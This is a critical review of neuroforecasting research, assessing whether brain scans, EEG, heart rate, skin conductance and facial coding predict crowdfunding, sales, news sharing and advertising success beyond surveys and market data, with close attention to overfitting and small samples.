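| Market | Volunteers' choices | Volunteers' brain activity | Both |
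|---|---|---|---|
| Film projects, everyone | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Film projects, most similar quarter | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Film projects, least similar quarter | 8% | 23% | 27% |
| Videos, everyone | 0.5% | 22% | 23% |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.4% | 19% | 19% |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 4% | 23% | 27% |

The results for the film projects match the theory's prediction. The volunteers' choices forecast the preferences of similar people fairly well and those of dissimilar people poorly, while the accuracy of forecasts from brain activity hardly changed. When the volunteers resembled the market, choices and brain activity forecast it about equally well, and combining them worked much better than using either alone. This is the best sign in the study that the two contain different information.

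The video results support the theory less than the paper's summary implies. The volunteers' choices failed to forecast the choices of even the people most like them, so a poor demographic match cannot explain the failure. The 4% figure for the least similar quarter isn't a success either, because the relationship was negative. In both experiments, the volunteers and the internet users also did somewhat different tasks. In the film experiment, for example, the volunteers decided whether to spend real money on one project at a time, while the internet users picked one of two projects without paying. Choices depend on how the options are presented, so this difference would tend to hurt a forecast based on choices more than one based on a first reaction.

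These percentages all come from models fitted to the same 32 or 36 items they describe, which especially inflates the figures for models with more predictors. Adjusted R-squared corrects for the number of predictors. For the full markets, adding brain activity to the volunteers' choices raises it from 0.07 to 0.25 for film projects and from slightly below zero to 0.14 for videos. These gains are respectable, but imprecise because there are so few items. The table implies that accumbens activity alone correlated at about 0.46 with preferences for the film projects, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.69.

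When researchers in this field call a forecast "out of sample", they often mean only that nobody scanned the people in the market. *From metric to model* (Ramsøy, 2026) notes that most neuroforecasting studies use correlation or regression to relate a group's average response to outcomes. It argues that this shows brain activity contains information about a market, but does not produce a system that can evaluate a new advertisement without further scans. Ramsøy works for Neurons, a neuromarketing company, so this criticism comes from inside the industry.

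It is also strange to use a scanner to forecast a market made up of people answering questions online, since a company could just ask them. Their answers would have told it little about Kickstarter, however. The preferences of the 2,956 internet users correlated at only 0.12 with the projects' outcomes on the real site, and the equivalent figure for the videos was 0.24. The small number of volunteers in the original study therefore doesn't fully explain why their choices failed to predict outcomes.

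The weak correlation between the two markets is consistent with the idea of a shared value. If accumbens activity correlates at about 0.45 with each of two outcomes that have nothing else in common, those outcomes will correlate with each other at only about 0.2 (0.45 × 0.45). With 36 projects, a measured correlation of 0.12 is well within sampling error of 0.2.

#### How many people to scan

Genevsky and colleagues conclude that 20 to 25 volunteers are enough. For each group size they tested, they drew 1,000 random groups from the people they had scanned. The typical p-value for accumbens activity fell below 0.05 once a group had 14 people for the film projects and 23 for the videos.

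This estimate is too optimistic because it uses the median, so about half of the groups of that size would still miss the threshold. All the groups also came from one set of volunteers who had seen the same items and who, taken together, already showed the effect. We therefore can't tell from this exercise whether 25 new people looking at 36 new projects would show it too. The film data imply that two people's accumbens responses correlate at about 0.024. At that correlation, the average of 25 people's responses has a reliability of only about 0.38. Reaching 0.8 would take around 160 people, which would make the cost of scanning a serious concern.

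### How much the analyst's decisions matter

To turn brain scans into a number, researchers have to decide how to correct for head movement, how much to smooth the images, which regions to examine and where to set the threshold for calling a result real. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured how much these decisions matter in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, known as NARPS. They gave 70 teams the same fMRI data, from people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses.

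No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On five of the nine hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported an effect and the rest reported none. Many teams had produced similar maps of brain activity at earlier stages and diverged only later. When the organisers pooled the maps, they found a good deal of agreement. The data contained a signal, but a single team's conclusion about whether there was an effect was unreliable.

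The teams had no reason to want a particular answer, but a researcher who hopes to forecast song sales does, and can try several brain regions, time windows and statistical corrections until one of them works. This can happen without cheating, because each choice can seem sensible once the researcher has seen the results. Preregistration prevents it by having researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data.

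Chan, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signals predict information sharing across cultures*, ran one of the few preregistered tests of neuroforecasting. They used brain data from an earlier study of 80 news articles to train two models to predict how often people shared each article. One model used average activity in nine sets of brain regions that earlier research had linked to functions such as valuing things, thinking about oneself and understanding other people. The other used 5,137 voxels, the small cubes of tissue that make up a brain image. They published both models with their weights fixed, then scanned 94 new people in the United States and the Netherlands as they read summaries of 96 different New York Times articles.

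On the 80 old articles, the voxel model's scores had a standardised coefficient of 0.80 with sharing on Facebook, compared with 0.14 for the regional model. On the new articles, the voxel model's coefficient fell to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the regional model's fell to 0.08, which is small but significant. The voxel model had thousands of voxels to choose from and had fitted chance patterns in the old articles. If the researchers had tested the models only on those articles, they could have reported the voxel model as a success.

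The new data also show that adding brain activity to people's ratings improves the forecast. Averaged over all the volunteers, ratings of how much they wanted to read each article correlated at 0.30 with how often others shared it, and so accounted for 9% of the variation. Adding the regional brain score raised this to 16%. Among the Americans alone it rose from 15% to 20%, and among the Dutch from 2.5% to 8%. Americans' ratings forecast the sharing of these American articles better than Dutch readers' ratings did, while the brain score did about equally well in both countries. Genevsky and colleagues found the same pattern with the film projects, using different volunteers, material and brain regions.

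This result is stronger than most in the field, with some reservations. The researchers fixed the weights inside the brain score in advance, but they chose the balance between that score and the ratings by fitting it to the new articles. They had also preregistered a combined score of the ratings and both brain models. Its coefficient was 0.075, slightly below the 0.081 for the ratings alone, so adding the scans in that way gained nothing. The questionnaire was weaker than it could have been because it asked about reading an article, not sharing it. The articles dated from 2016 to 2019 and the scans took place in 2021, so the models were predicting outcomes that had already happened. The Kickstarter study remains unusual in forecasting something that had not.

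Activity in the nucleus accumbens, on which the crowdfunding and video forecasts depend, failed to forecast stock prices in a preregistered test. Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, scanned people as they watched the prices of real stocks and decided whether to invest. In the first experiment, accumbens activity forecast whether a price would rise or fall next, and activity in the anterior insula forecast whether it would change direction. In a preregistered second experiment with new people and new stocks, only the insula result held up. That result is impressive because neither the volunteers' investment choices nor standard stock indicators forecast the price movements.

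### Whether the same brain regions work everywhere

Pooling many studies is another way to reduce the influence of any one team's decisions. *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, the pooled analysis of 16 fMRI datasets, also covered "effectiveness at scale", meaning clicks, donations, views and similar behaviour by large groups of people who had not been scanned. Activity related to reward and social thinking was associated with success in these groups too, and brain activity added information about that success beyond the scanned volunteers' own reports.

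The effect was small. The researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a "common currency" for effective communication*, that Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was about 0.22 at the population level. That is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.11, whereas individual neuroforecasting studies have often reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. Part of the gap comes from combining films, banners and health campaigns, whose success researchers measure in different ways, and from using single responses where the individual studies average over a group first. Part of it is probably because small studies are more likely to be published when their estimates are too high.

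The co-authors, who include Knutson, Genevsky, Boksem, Smidts and Falk, pooled data from their own laboratories. So the analysis is a fair summary of what this community has found, but not an independent check on it.

It also only partly supports the accumbens theory. According to Dolan, the activity that still predicted large-scale outcomes after controlling for the volunteers' stated opinions was in the mentalizing system, a network that people use to work out what others think and feel. This network includes the medial prefrontal cortex, the region whose activity was supposedly too personal to generalise. Similarly, in the news study, activity related to oneself (coefficient 0.07) and to other people (0.06) tracked sharing at least as closely as activity related to value (0.04).

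The broader idea behind the theory, that quick emotional reactions are widely shared, has more support. Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* reports that, to the researchers' surprise, activity in regions associated with emotion correlated with a message's success in large audiences but did not predict how the scanned volunteers themselves responded. This is what one would expect if most people share an emotional response to a message and something more personal then decides what each of them does. Similarly, Chan (2023), in *Neural signals of video advertisement liking*, found that signals of emotion and memory were the earliest to predict how much people would like a commercial, just after its first three seconds, and that the emotional signals then became less predictive.

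Knutson and Genevsky suggest that different markets may depend on different parts of the decision. The accumbens would matter for pleasures such as films, the insula for avoiding losses, as with insurance, and the prefrontal cortex for products that involve other people or the distant future. This would reconcile the results on films, stocks and news, but it could accommodate almost any other results too, because researchers can usually find a reason why a given region suits a given market. They can test the idea only if they name the region before they see the outcome.

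A forecaster needs to know which brain region to measure and whether more activity there predicts a better or worse result. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* compared brain responses to anti-smoking banners with how often people clicked on them in a national campaign. Banners that produced stronger brain signatures of negative emotion and vividness got fewer clicks, so an advertiser who assumed that stronger reactions meant more clicks would have picked the wrong ones. A frightening banner might still put some people off cigarettes without making them click. But an advertiser who wants clicks could learn the direction of the relationship only by comparing scans with the results of earlier campaigns, and those results would already be a guide to which banners work.

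## Do brain data still help when set against good surveys and sales records?

A company with results from earlier campaigns usually also has customer surveys, prices and years of sales records, but neuroforecasting studies rarely include any of these. Varga, Tusche and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sales of New Consumer Packaged Products with fMRI, Behavioral, Survey and Market Data*, list 15 earlier studies and note that all but one compared brain data only with other data from a few people in a laboratory, usually the same people whose brains were measured. Brain data can predict better than those other data and still be useless to a company that can survey 1,500 customers.

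### Six ways to test a commercial

The exception on that list is *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures*, in which Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) showed 277 people 37 30-second television commercials for 15 brands. In a questionnaire, 186 of them rated how much they liked each commercial, how familiar it was and how likely they were to buy the product, and they later tried to recognise images from it. Eighty of the 186 also took an implicit association test, which infers attitudes and memories from how fast people sort words and pictures. Another 29 people watched while the researchers tracked their gaze, heart rate, skin conductance and breathing, 33 watched in an fMRI scanner, and 29 wore EEG caps.

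The researchers wanted to explain each commercial's advertising elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.14, a company that advertises 10% more sells about 1.4% more. Elasticity is closer to a measure of influence than the outcomes in most forecasting studies, because it is meant to capture only what the commercial adds. Sales alone can be high despite a useless commercial if the brand is popular.

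Five companies supplied market data, covering 26 of the 37 commercials. The amount of advertising was measured in gross rating points, the percentage of the target audience reached multiplied by the number of times they saw the commercial. If 40% of the audience sees it three times, that makes 120 points. Because people remember commercials for a while, the researchers turned these points into a stock of "goodwill" that fades from week to week:

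goodwill this week = 0.9 × goodwill last week + this week's rating points.

They then estimated how sales or market share moved with goodwill, controlling for things like the season, prices and promotions. They assumed the figure of 0.9 because some commercials had run too briefly to show how fast their effect wore off. At that rate, about 35% of the effect remains after ten weeks.

These elasticities are shaky. The commercials had already run nationwide, so the researchers could only compare weeks with more advertising to weeks with less. If a company advertises more when it expects sales to rise anyway, this comparison overstates the commercial's effect. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest running commercials in randomly chosen regions instead. Of the 21 commercials with a published standard error, only ten had elasticities statistically different from zero at the usual 5% threshold. The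 other five elasticities came from a financial company that calculated them itself and did not disclose how. They averaged 0.38, about three times the average for the rest.

Questionnaires were by far the best single source of information about elasticity. Adding them to a model based only on which company had made each commercial raised adjusted R-squared by 72%, from about 0.31 to 0.54. The researchers then added the other methods to the questionnaire model one at a time.

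| Method added to the questionnaires | Adjusted R-squared | Change from 0.54 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 0.856 | +59.4% | 0.011 |
| Implicit association test | 0.580 | +8.0% | 0.471 |
| EEG | 0.521 | −3.0% | 0.399 |
| Eye tracking | 0.498 | −7.3% | 0.389 |
| Heart rate, skin conductance and breathing | 0.378 | −29.6% | 0.949 |

Only fMRI improved the model significantly. (The paper's text describes fMRI as the only method that raised adjusted R-squared at all, but its table also shows the small gain from the implicit test.) Of the four brain regions in the fMRI model, only the ventral striatum had a significant coefficient, and its effect was modest. For a commercial with an elasticity of 0.14, one standard deviation more activity in this region would correspond to an elasticity of about 0.16.

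The cheaper instruments mostly gave the same information as the questionnaires. EEG and eye tracking were moderately good predictors on their own, but no longer were once the model included the questionnaires, much like the sweat readings in the snack example. Heart rate did carry some information, since people's hearts slowed more during commercials they liked (r = 0.37) and commercials that made them more inclined to buy the product (r = 0.46). Skin conductance did not correlate significantly with any questionnaire measure, and it did not help explain elasticity either.

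This is a weak test of the fast instruments, though. Only 29 people supplied each kind of reading, and the researchers averaged the readings over the full 30 seconds, which would hide a jump in heart rate when the brand appeared. Bryan Bollinger, a co-author, acknowledges in Fuqua School of Business' *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success* that the study may have had too little data to detect what the other methods add. He calls the evidence for fMRI "preliminary".

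### Nineteen coefficients for 26 commercials

That caution is justified, because the fMRI model estimates 19 coefficients from only 26 commercials. The coefficients are a constant, five terms for the companies, three for liking, familiarity and recognition, six for purchase intent (one for each company and one for a competitor) and four for brain regions.

A model this flexible can overfit, meaning it fits chance patterns in the data as well as real ones. Eighteen columns of random numbers would have accounted for 72% of the variation on average (18/25), compared with 96% for the fMRI model before any adjustment.

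The coefficients show signs of overfitting. The model estimates a separate effect of purchase intent for each company from only three to five commercials. Commercials that made people more inclined to buy had much higher elasticities for one consumer-goods company but lower ones for another. The first company's coefficient is 4.2 when the model includes eye tracking and 8.3 when it includes fMRI. With plenty of data, swapping one set of extra measures for another would not usually double an estimated effect.

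The fMRI result still has some value despite overfitting, because its p-value of 0.011 already accounts for the number of coefficients. The questionnaire model left about 20% of the variation unexplained. The four brain measures explained 80% of that remainder, whereas four columns of random numbers would have explained about 36% of it on average.

But the 0.856 doesn't reliably indicate how well the model would forecast new commercials. Adjusted R-squared estimates how well a model would do if its coefficients were exactly right, and these were estimated imprecisely, from only seven more observations than coefficients. Under standard assumptions about normally distributed data, an adjusted R-squared of 0.856 in a model of this size corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.40 on new commercials. The same calculation for the questionnaire model gives a figure below zero, which is worse than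 forecasting the average elasticity every time. The scans would still help, but both models have too many coefficients for so little data, and Venkatraman and colleagues did not test either one on held-out commercials.

Their tables also mark coefficients as noteworthy from p < 0.20, while most psychology journals start at 0.05. This affects some of the questionnaire results but not the main fMRI result. A more serious problem is that fMRI was the best of five methods, and the best of five will look good partly by luck. The researchers do note that they had theoretical reasons for each comparison, and that fMRI almost passes a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment that multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. The corrected value is 0.055 (five times 0.011), just above the usual threshold.

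The Advertising Research Foundation and corporate sponsors funded the study, which grew out of the foundation's Neuro 2 project. The sponsors were advertisers, who buy these tests and have little reason to favor an expensive one. The results were also bad for vendors of EEG and biometrics, so the funding is less of a concern than the small number of commercials tested.

### Groceries at a German supermarket chain

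A large German food retailer gave Varga and colleagues weekly sales figures for 56 foods and drinks. After exclusions, they fitted their models to 34 products launched before November 2016 and tested them by forecasting sales of 17 launched later.

The researchers compared four kinds of data. The market data were each product's price, its promotions and whether it was a food or a drink. A survey of 1,451 people, chosen to resemble the chain's customers, covered how desirable the products were, how successful they seemed and whether people would buy them at the listed price. The other two kinds came from 44 people in their twenties and thirties, mostly students, who made purchase decisions in an fMRI scanner with €40 to spend. One was their decisions, and the other was their brain activity in the ventral striatum, the insula and part of the medial prefrontal cortex.

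The measure of success was the average percentage error. If a product sells 10 units in a week and the forecast was 6 or 14, the error is 40%. The simplest model predicted that every new product would sell as well as the average older one. Its error was 84%. The table shows the error on the 17 new products for every combination of data.

| Other data in the model | Error without brain scans | Error with brain scans |
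|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 60% |
| Laboratory purchases | 82% | 59% |
| Customer survey | 81% | 85% |
| Market data | 69% | 55% |
| Purchases and survey | 70% | 75% |
| Purchases and market data | 68% | 54% |
| Market data and survey | 71% | 55% |
| Purchases, market data and survey | 61% | 51% |

Brain scans alone did better than any other single source, and better than the other three combined. The bottom row comes closest to testing whether scans add to what a well-informed retailer already knows, and there they reduced the error by about a sixth. This is stronger evidence than the study of commercials provides, because the models were tested on products they had not been fitted to.

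Surprisingly, though, adding the survey to the brain scans raised the error from 60% to 85%, which Varga and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They had 1,600 weekly sales figures for the older products, but each product's survey and brain scores were the same every week, so the model was in effect learning from 34 cases. The version with all the data predicted slightly lower sales for products that customers found more desirable, which is hard to believe as a real effect. A simpler use of the survey, such as a single score for each product, might have compared better with the brain scans.

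The 84% baseline is also easy to beat. Percentage errors tend to be larger when a forecast is too high than when it is too low. A forecast of 4 units is off by 167% if a product sells 1.5, but by only 56% if it sells 9. A retailer could therefore reduce this error by forecasting less than the average, without collecting any data. This makes the improvement over the baseline less impressive, though it does not explain why scans helped models that already had market data.

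The study also wasn't quite a forecast, because the researchers ran the survey and the scans in the summer of 2018, and the sales they were predicting ended in January of that year. Only 5% of respondents said they had bought the newer products before, but people can know that a drink is popular without having bought it, and that knowledge could have improved the predictions from both the survey and the scans.

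The direction of the brain signals is harder to explain. In the study of commercials, more activity in the ventral striatum went with better results. In the supermarket study, products that produced more activity there when people first saw them sold less. The relationship turned positive when the researchers used activity from a few seconds later, with the price also on the screen, and the accuracy of the forecasts hardly changed. The sign for the insula also differed from the one found in earlier work on crowdfunding. As with the anti-smoking banners, the retailer could learn whether more activity meant higher or lower sales only from its own older products.

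Varga and colleagues checked whether their results depended on particular products by moving the cut-off date four weeks in either direction and by dropping the best seller or the two worst sellers. Scans alone beat market data alone in every check. But without the best seller, the model with all the data had a higher error (63%) than scans alone (58%), and moving the date four weeks later cut the baseline error from 84% to 60%. With so few products, one or two can change which combination of data looks best. All of these checks also reuse the same scans of 44 people.

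### How the findings changed before publication

The final version of the study, *Do fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers* (Albuquerque, Tusche and colleagues, 2026, Journal of Marketing Research), uses the same retailer, products and volunteers but predicts two outcomes: the share of the chain's nearly 7,000 stores that chose to stock a product, and how much each of those stores sold. It also replaces ordinary regression with decision trees, which sort products by a series of yes-or-no questions, and LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero to limit overfitting.

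The survey now predicts one of the two outcomes better than brain scans do. *Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that adding the survey to market data reduced the error in predicting which products stores would stock by 11.3%, while brain scans did poorly. For sales per store, scans improved the forecast by 18% compared with market data. The 2021 paper reported a 28.6% improvement, but that was compared with the simplest model. Compared with market data, the 2021 improvement was about 20% (from 69% to 55%), so the estimate has barely changed.

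The best predictor of what store managers would stock was a survey question about whether other people would buy the product, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They Don't)*. The researchers suggest that managers make a similar judgement. But respondents may simply have noticed which products were in every shop, since many had been on sale for years by the time of the survey.

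The researchers also found that the survey predicted equally well whether the answers came from the 1,451 customers or from the 44 people they had scanned. This is relevant to the complaint that brain data have only beaten small, unrepresentative groups, because here a large, representative group did no better than the 44. The result fits the arithmetic of averaging, but it is harder to reconcile with Genevsky and colleagues' idea that choices forecast badly when the volunteers differ from the market. With only 56 products, however, there could be a useful difference in accuracy between the two surveys that was too small to detect statistically.

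A new claim is that scans help most with products that customers rate as innovative. The argument is that people can say whether they would buy another brand of cola, but not whether they would buy something unlike anything they have tried. This is plausible and fits the evidence that intentions predict behaviour best when people have firm plans. But the claim was not among the main results in 2021, and dividing 56 products by novelty leaves few in each group. Someone would need to repeat the test on a new set of innovative products before a company relied on the claim.

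### What a better forecast is worth

A retailer that orders too much of a product pays to store it, and one that orders too little loses sales. In 2021, Varga and colleagues obtained quotes of €29,000 and €35,000 for a scanning study like theirs, and €10,000 to €22,000 for the survey. They estimated that the scans would save about €27,000 on the 17 new products if the retailer took four weeks to correct its orders, and €54,000 if it took eight. The survey would save only €3,400 to €6,800.

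The calculation multiplies the reduction in error by the value of a week's stock, the number of weeks and a holding cost of 20%. It therefore applies the 20% to the value of the retailer's excess stock every week, although a holding cost of that size is normally annual. At 20% a year, the scans would save only about €500 to €1,000, a small fraction of their price.

Another problem is that the savings come from the first four or eight weeks after launch, but the researchers excluded each product's first eight weeks from their data because sales are erratic while shops stock up. So they measured accuracy in a period when, by their own assumption, the retailer would already have corrected its orders using real sales.

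The later estimates are more favorable. INSEAD Knowledge puts the cost at about €30,000 for scans and €15,000 for a survey of 50 products, and the annual savings across the chain at about €56,000 from scans alone. Using both would cost €50,000 and save about €225,000, four times as much as scans alone, so the case for buying scans depends heavily on also having a good survey. Smaller chains would save less, because a study costs the same however many shops use the forecast.

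Avoiding a failed launch could be worth far more than trimming stock. Varga and colleagues mention that Danone spent over €10 million introducing a yogurt called Essensis, which later failed. That money would pay for more than 300 scanning studies. But the supermarket study included only products that had already launched, so it did not test whether scans can identify products a company shouldn't launch.

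### The records of an online platform

Neither project tested brain data against the kind of data a large online platform has. The supermarket models had no information on who had bought what, and their sales history was only an average for older products. A platform can record what each user clicked on, how long they watched and what they bought afterwards, for millions of people and thousands of earlier advertisements.

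The platform can also run experiments cheaply. Suppose 1% of people click on one version of an advertisement and 1.1% click on another. If the platform shows each version to about 165,000 randomly chosen users, it has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. It can find the gap by counting clicks, while a brain-scan study of 44 people would have to predict it in advance.

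The closest evidence comes from research on pictures. *The Champion of Images* used brain research to identify features of hotel photographs that might affect whether people click on them, such as implied motion and whether a scene looks easy to move through. These features explained some of the variation in clicks that existing image measures missed, after controlling for the hotel's quality and price. *NeuroViT* (2026) describes software trained on fMRI data to score product images in a similar way. Both papers concern the content of pictures, and a platform could also learn which content attracts clicks from its own records. The hotel study compared its features with other image measures, not with a model trained on users' past behaviour.

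Brain data would be most likely to help where other data are scarce, as with a new kind of product, a user who has just joined or an outcome that takes months to appear. A new advertisement also starts with little data, but the shortage is brief because each viewer adds more.

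## Do heart rate, sweat, gaze and facial expression add anything?

An AI system is unlikely to have access to a brain scanner, but it will probably have access to a camera or smartwatch data. If these cheap signals revealed things that people cannot report, a persuader could learn those things about millions of people. In the six-method test of commercials, the signals added nothing to questionnaires. But that test was small, and other researchers have reported much better results, including 97% accuracy in identifying hit songs.

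### Agreeing with a questionnaire

In their August 2026 meta-analysis, *Neurophysiological Correlates of Consumer Responses*, Pamfili, Karakoç and Ülker screened 3,109 records and based their overall estimate on 22 studies published between 2010 and 2024. The studies related EEG, eye tracking, skin conductance or a mix of measures to purchase intention, brand attitude, ad evaluation or preference.

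Among the studies that reported correlations, the average was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.61. The paper may give this interval on a transformed scale that meta-analysts use, because the interval is symmetrical only on that scale. If so, the upper end is a correlation of about 0.54. Among the studies that compared averages, the typical difference was 0.47 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.75. For groups of equal size, this is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23.

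Results varied widely, and between 77% and 84% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to what the next study will find. Pamfili and colleagues tested whether features of the studies explained this variation, but none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. With only 22 studies in two pools, they could easily have missed a real gap between, say, sweat and gaze. They also found signs of publication bias among the studies that reported differences, although the effect remained significant after they adjusted for it.

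Most of these outcomes are things people say when asked. A correlation of 0.33 with purchase intention shows that a bodily signal partly agrees with the questionnaire. It does not show that the signal predicts purchases, let alone purchases that the questionnaire misses. Let a be the questionnaire's correlation with behaviour, b the signal's correlation with behaviour, and c the correlation between the questionnaire and the signal. The share of the variation in behaviour that the two account for together is

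R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²).

Suppose a is 0.53, the average for intentions, and c is 0.33. If the signal predicts behaviour only because it reflects intention, as with the sweat readings in the snack example, b is 0.53 × 0.33 = 0.17, and R² stays at 28%, the same as for the questionnaire alone. Even if b were 0.30, R² would rise only to 30%.

A signal that only gives the same information as a questionnaire can still be useful when you can't use a questionnaire. People don't stop to rate each sentence of a conversation, but a camera might estimate the ratings they would have given. This would be a smaller advantage than detecting feelings people can't describe, because they could have given those ratings themselves if asked.

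### What each signal tracks

In *The heart, brain, and body of marketing* (2022), Baldo, Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether bodily signals mean the same thing for different kinds of material. The researchers, from Temple University and the market-research company Ipsos, showed 20 television commercials, 49 emotional pictures and 16 emotional video clips to 93 people in New York. After each one, people rated how intense and how pleasant their feelings were.

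The researchers recorded skin conductance and the time between heartbeats, which lengthens as the heart slows. They also recorded frontal alpha asymmetry, an EEG measure that compares one brain rhythm on the left and right sides of the forehead. Neuromarketers often interpret this asymmetry as a sign that someone wants to approach or avoid something. The table shows how each signal correlated with people's ratings, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

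| Signal | Rating | Pictures | Commercials | Video clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Intensity | 0.38* | 0.81* | 0.60* |
| Skin conductance | Pleasantness | −0.03 | 0.33 | −0.29 |
| Time between heartbeats | Intensity | 0.23 | 0.50* | 0.40 |
| Time between heartbeats | Pleasantness | −0.54* | 0.01 | −0.87* |
| EEG asymmetry | Intensity | −0.09 | Not significant | 0.10 |
| EEG asymmetry | Pleasantness | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.02 |

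Skin conductance consistently tracked the intensity of people's feelings but not whether the feelings were pleasant. People's hearts slowed more for unpleasant pictures and clips, but heart rate did not track how pleasant they found the commercials. Baldo and colleagues say this is because people did not rate any of the commercials as really unpleasant. That is reasonable, but few advertisers set out to make unpleasant commercials, so heart rate failed to measure pleasantness in the kind of material they would use it for.

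A slower heart is also ambiguous. In the six-method test, hearts slowed more during commercials that people liked and during those they later remembered, whereas here they slowed more for pictures and clips that people found unpleasant. Temple's own Fox School of Business got the memory result backwards in its summary of the six-method test, suggesting that a company seeking brand recognition might favour commercials that raise viewers' heart rates.

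The correlations in the table are also averages over roughly 90 people, and one person's watch would reveal much less. Unpleasant pictures lengthened the time between heartbeats by 21 milliseconds on average, and pleasant ones by 12. That 9-millisecond difference is about 1% of the time between beats at a resting pulse of 70. The reported test statistic implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 20 milliseconds across people. If it follows a bell curve, about three people in ten would have hearts that slow more for pleasant pictures, even when averaged over a whole set of pictures. An AI that assumed everyone's heart responds the same way would misread these people.

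### Strong reactions to bad advertisements

Intense feelings are not necessarily good for an advertiser. *Measuring Neural Arousal for Advertisements and Its Relationship With Advertising Success* (Eijlers, Boksem and Smidts, 2020) used EEG to measure arousal, which skin conductance also tracks. The researchers first showed 31 students 100 photographs that earlier viewers had rated as calm or exciting, and found the EEG pattern that distinguished the two. Then they looked for that pattern while the students viewed print advertisements. This is better than assuming in advance what a brain signal means, although attention and mental effort can produce a similar pattern.

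A separate panel of 1,260 Dutch adults rated the 150 advertisements. The panel found the advertisements that aroused the students more to be more noticeable (r = 0.20) but less likeable (r = −0.26). After the researchers controlled for product type, brand familiarity, brightness and contrast, the EEG measure explained an additional 3 percentage points of the variation in noticeability and 6 points of the variation in liking. Brand familiarity predicted liking more strongly than arousal did.

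The negative relationship with liking depended partly on 22 advertisements that used the human body in odd ways. One, for a hand sanitiser, showed a hand peeling the skin off another hand like a glove. Without these 22, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and was no longer significant. So an advertiser who used arousal to pick the best advertisement might choose one that people notice because it disgusts them. Eijlers and colleagues also measured success by a panel's opinions, not sales, and did not test whether EEG added anything to the students' own ratings.

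Facial expressions should solve this problem, since they are a better guide to pleasure. Some companies use facial coding, in which people or software classify the facial movements they see on video. *Uncovering Emotion* (Stipp and Woodard, 2011) includes one such company's description of its method. At Sensory Logic, trained coders study the movements of 43 facial muscles and match them to emotions such as happiness, fear and contempt. The method needs no sensors and works over the internet, so it allows large samples and an AI could use it too.

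The Temple and Ipsos study gives some reason for caution about reading facial expressions. The researchers chose 20 commercials from more than 800 for which Ipsos had facial-coding results, taking the ten with the strongest positive expressions and the ten with the strongest negative ones. The volunteers did not find any of the 20 really unpleasant. People may frown because they are concentrating, or look sad at a sad story that they enjoy. This isn't a direct test, because the ratings and the expressions came from different groups of viewers. But a persuader who treated a frown as dislike would probably have dropped some commercials that people were happy to watch.

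### Predicting memory and effectiveness

About 50 minutes after the commercials, Baldo and colleagues gave their volunteers a surprise memory test that mixed frames from the commercials with frames the volunteers had not seen. This is a better test of a bodily signal than another opinion question, because the answers can be marked right or wrong. How well people recognised a commercial correlated at 0.59 with the intensity of feeling they had reported, 0.56 with how much their hearts had slowed, and 0.42 with their skin conductance, though the last correlation was just short of statistical significance. EEG asymmetry did not help predict recognition.

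So asking people worked at least as well as measuring their physical responses. Applying the formula above to the published correlations shows what each signal would have added. Ratings of intensity alone account for 35% of the variation in recognition. Adding skin conductance raises this to only 36%, because it correlates so closely (0.81) with what people say about their feelings. Adding heart rate raises it to 45%, which would be useful if it held up, but with only 20 commercials, a gain that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

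For 15 of the commercials, Ipsos also had an effectiveness score from earlier surveys. The score combined how well 150 viewers remembered the brand with how much more interested they were in buying the product than 150 similar people who had not seen the commercial. Because of this comparison, the score partly measures influence, at least on what people say they will buy. Ipsos reports that commercials with higher scores produce larger increases in sales.

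EEG asymmetry and heart rate each correlated with this score at about 0.45, while the volunteers' ratings of their feelings and their skin conductance did not predict it. The EEG measure seemed to track the intention to buy, and heart rate seemed to track memory of the brand. Neither correlation reaches the usual 5% significance threshold, although the paper's discussion describes both measures as significant predictors. With 15 commercials, the 95% confidence interval around the EEG result runs from about −0.07 to 0.79.

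Combining EEG with heart rate raised R-squared from 21% to 33%. The paper gives a p-value of 0.09 for the improvement, but the test statistic it reports (F = 2.17) corresponds to about 0.17. The questionnaire also didn't include the obvious question of how likely the volunteers were to buy each product, even though other people's answers to that question make up part of the effectiveness score.

### Models that recognise the advertisement

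Some studies report far higher accuracy from machine-learning models that combine many bodily measures. For *Consumer Neuroscience-Based Metrics Predict Recall, Liking and Viewing Rates in Online Advertising* (2017), Guixeres, Bigné and colleagues recorded gaze, heart rate and EEG from 35 people as they watched eight Super Bowl commercials during a documentary. None of the nine gaze measures and only one of the 17 heart measures differed significantly between commercials that people liked and disliked. EEG distinguished them better, with stronger activity in several frequency bands during liked commercials.

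One gaze measure, the length of each look at the brand, did differ between commercials that people remembered and those they forgot. The paper's table shows longer looks in remembered commercials (0.76 seconds, against 0.63), but its text describes the opposite.

The researchers then trained a neural network to sort the commercials into four groups by their number of YouTube views. It correctly sorted 82.9% of the viewings they had held back for testing. However, they had held back individual viewings rather than whole commercials, so the network was tested on the same commercials it had trained on. For example, only one of the eight commercials had between 5 and 10 million views. The network trained on 24 viewings of that commercial and then correctly sorted the other nine.

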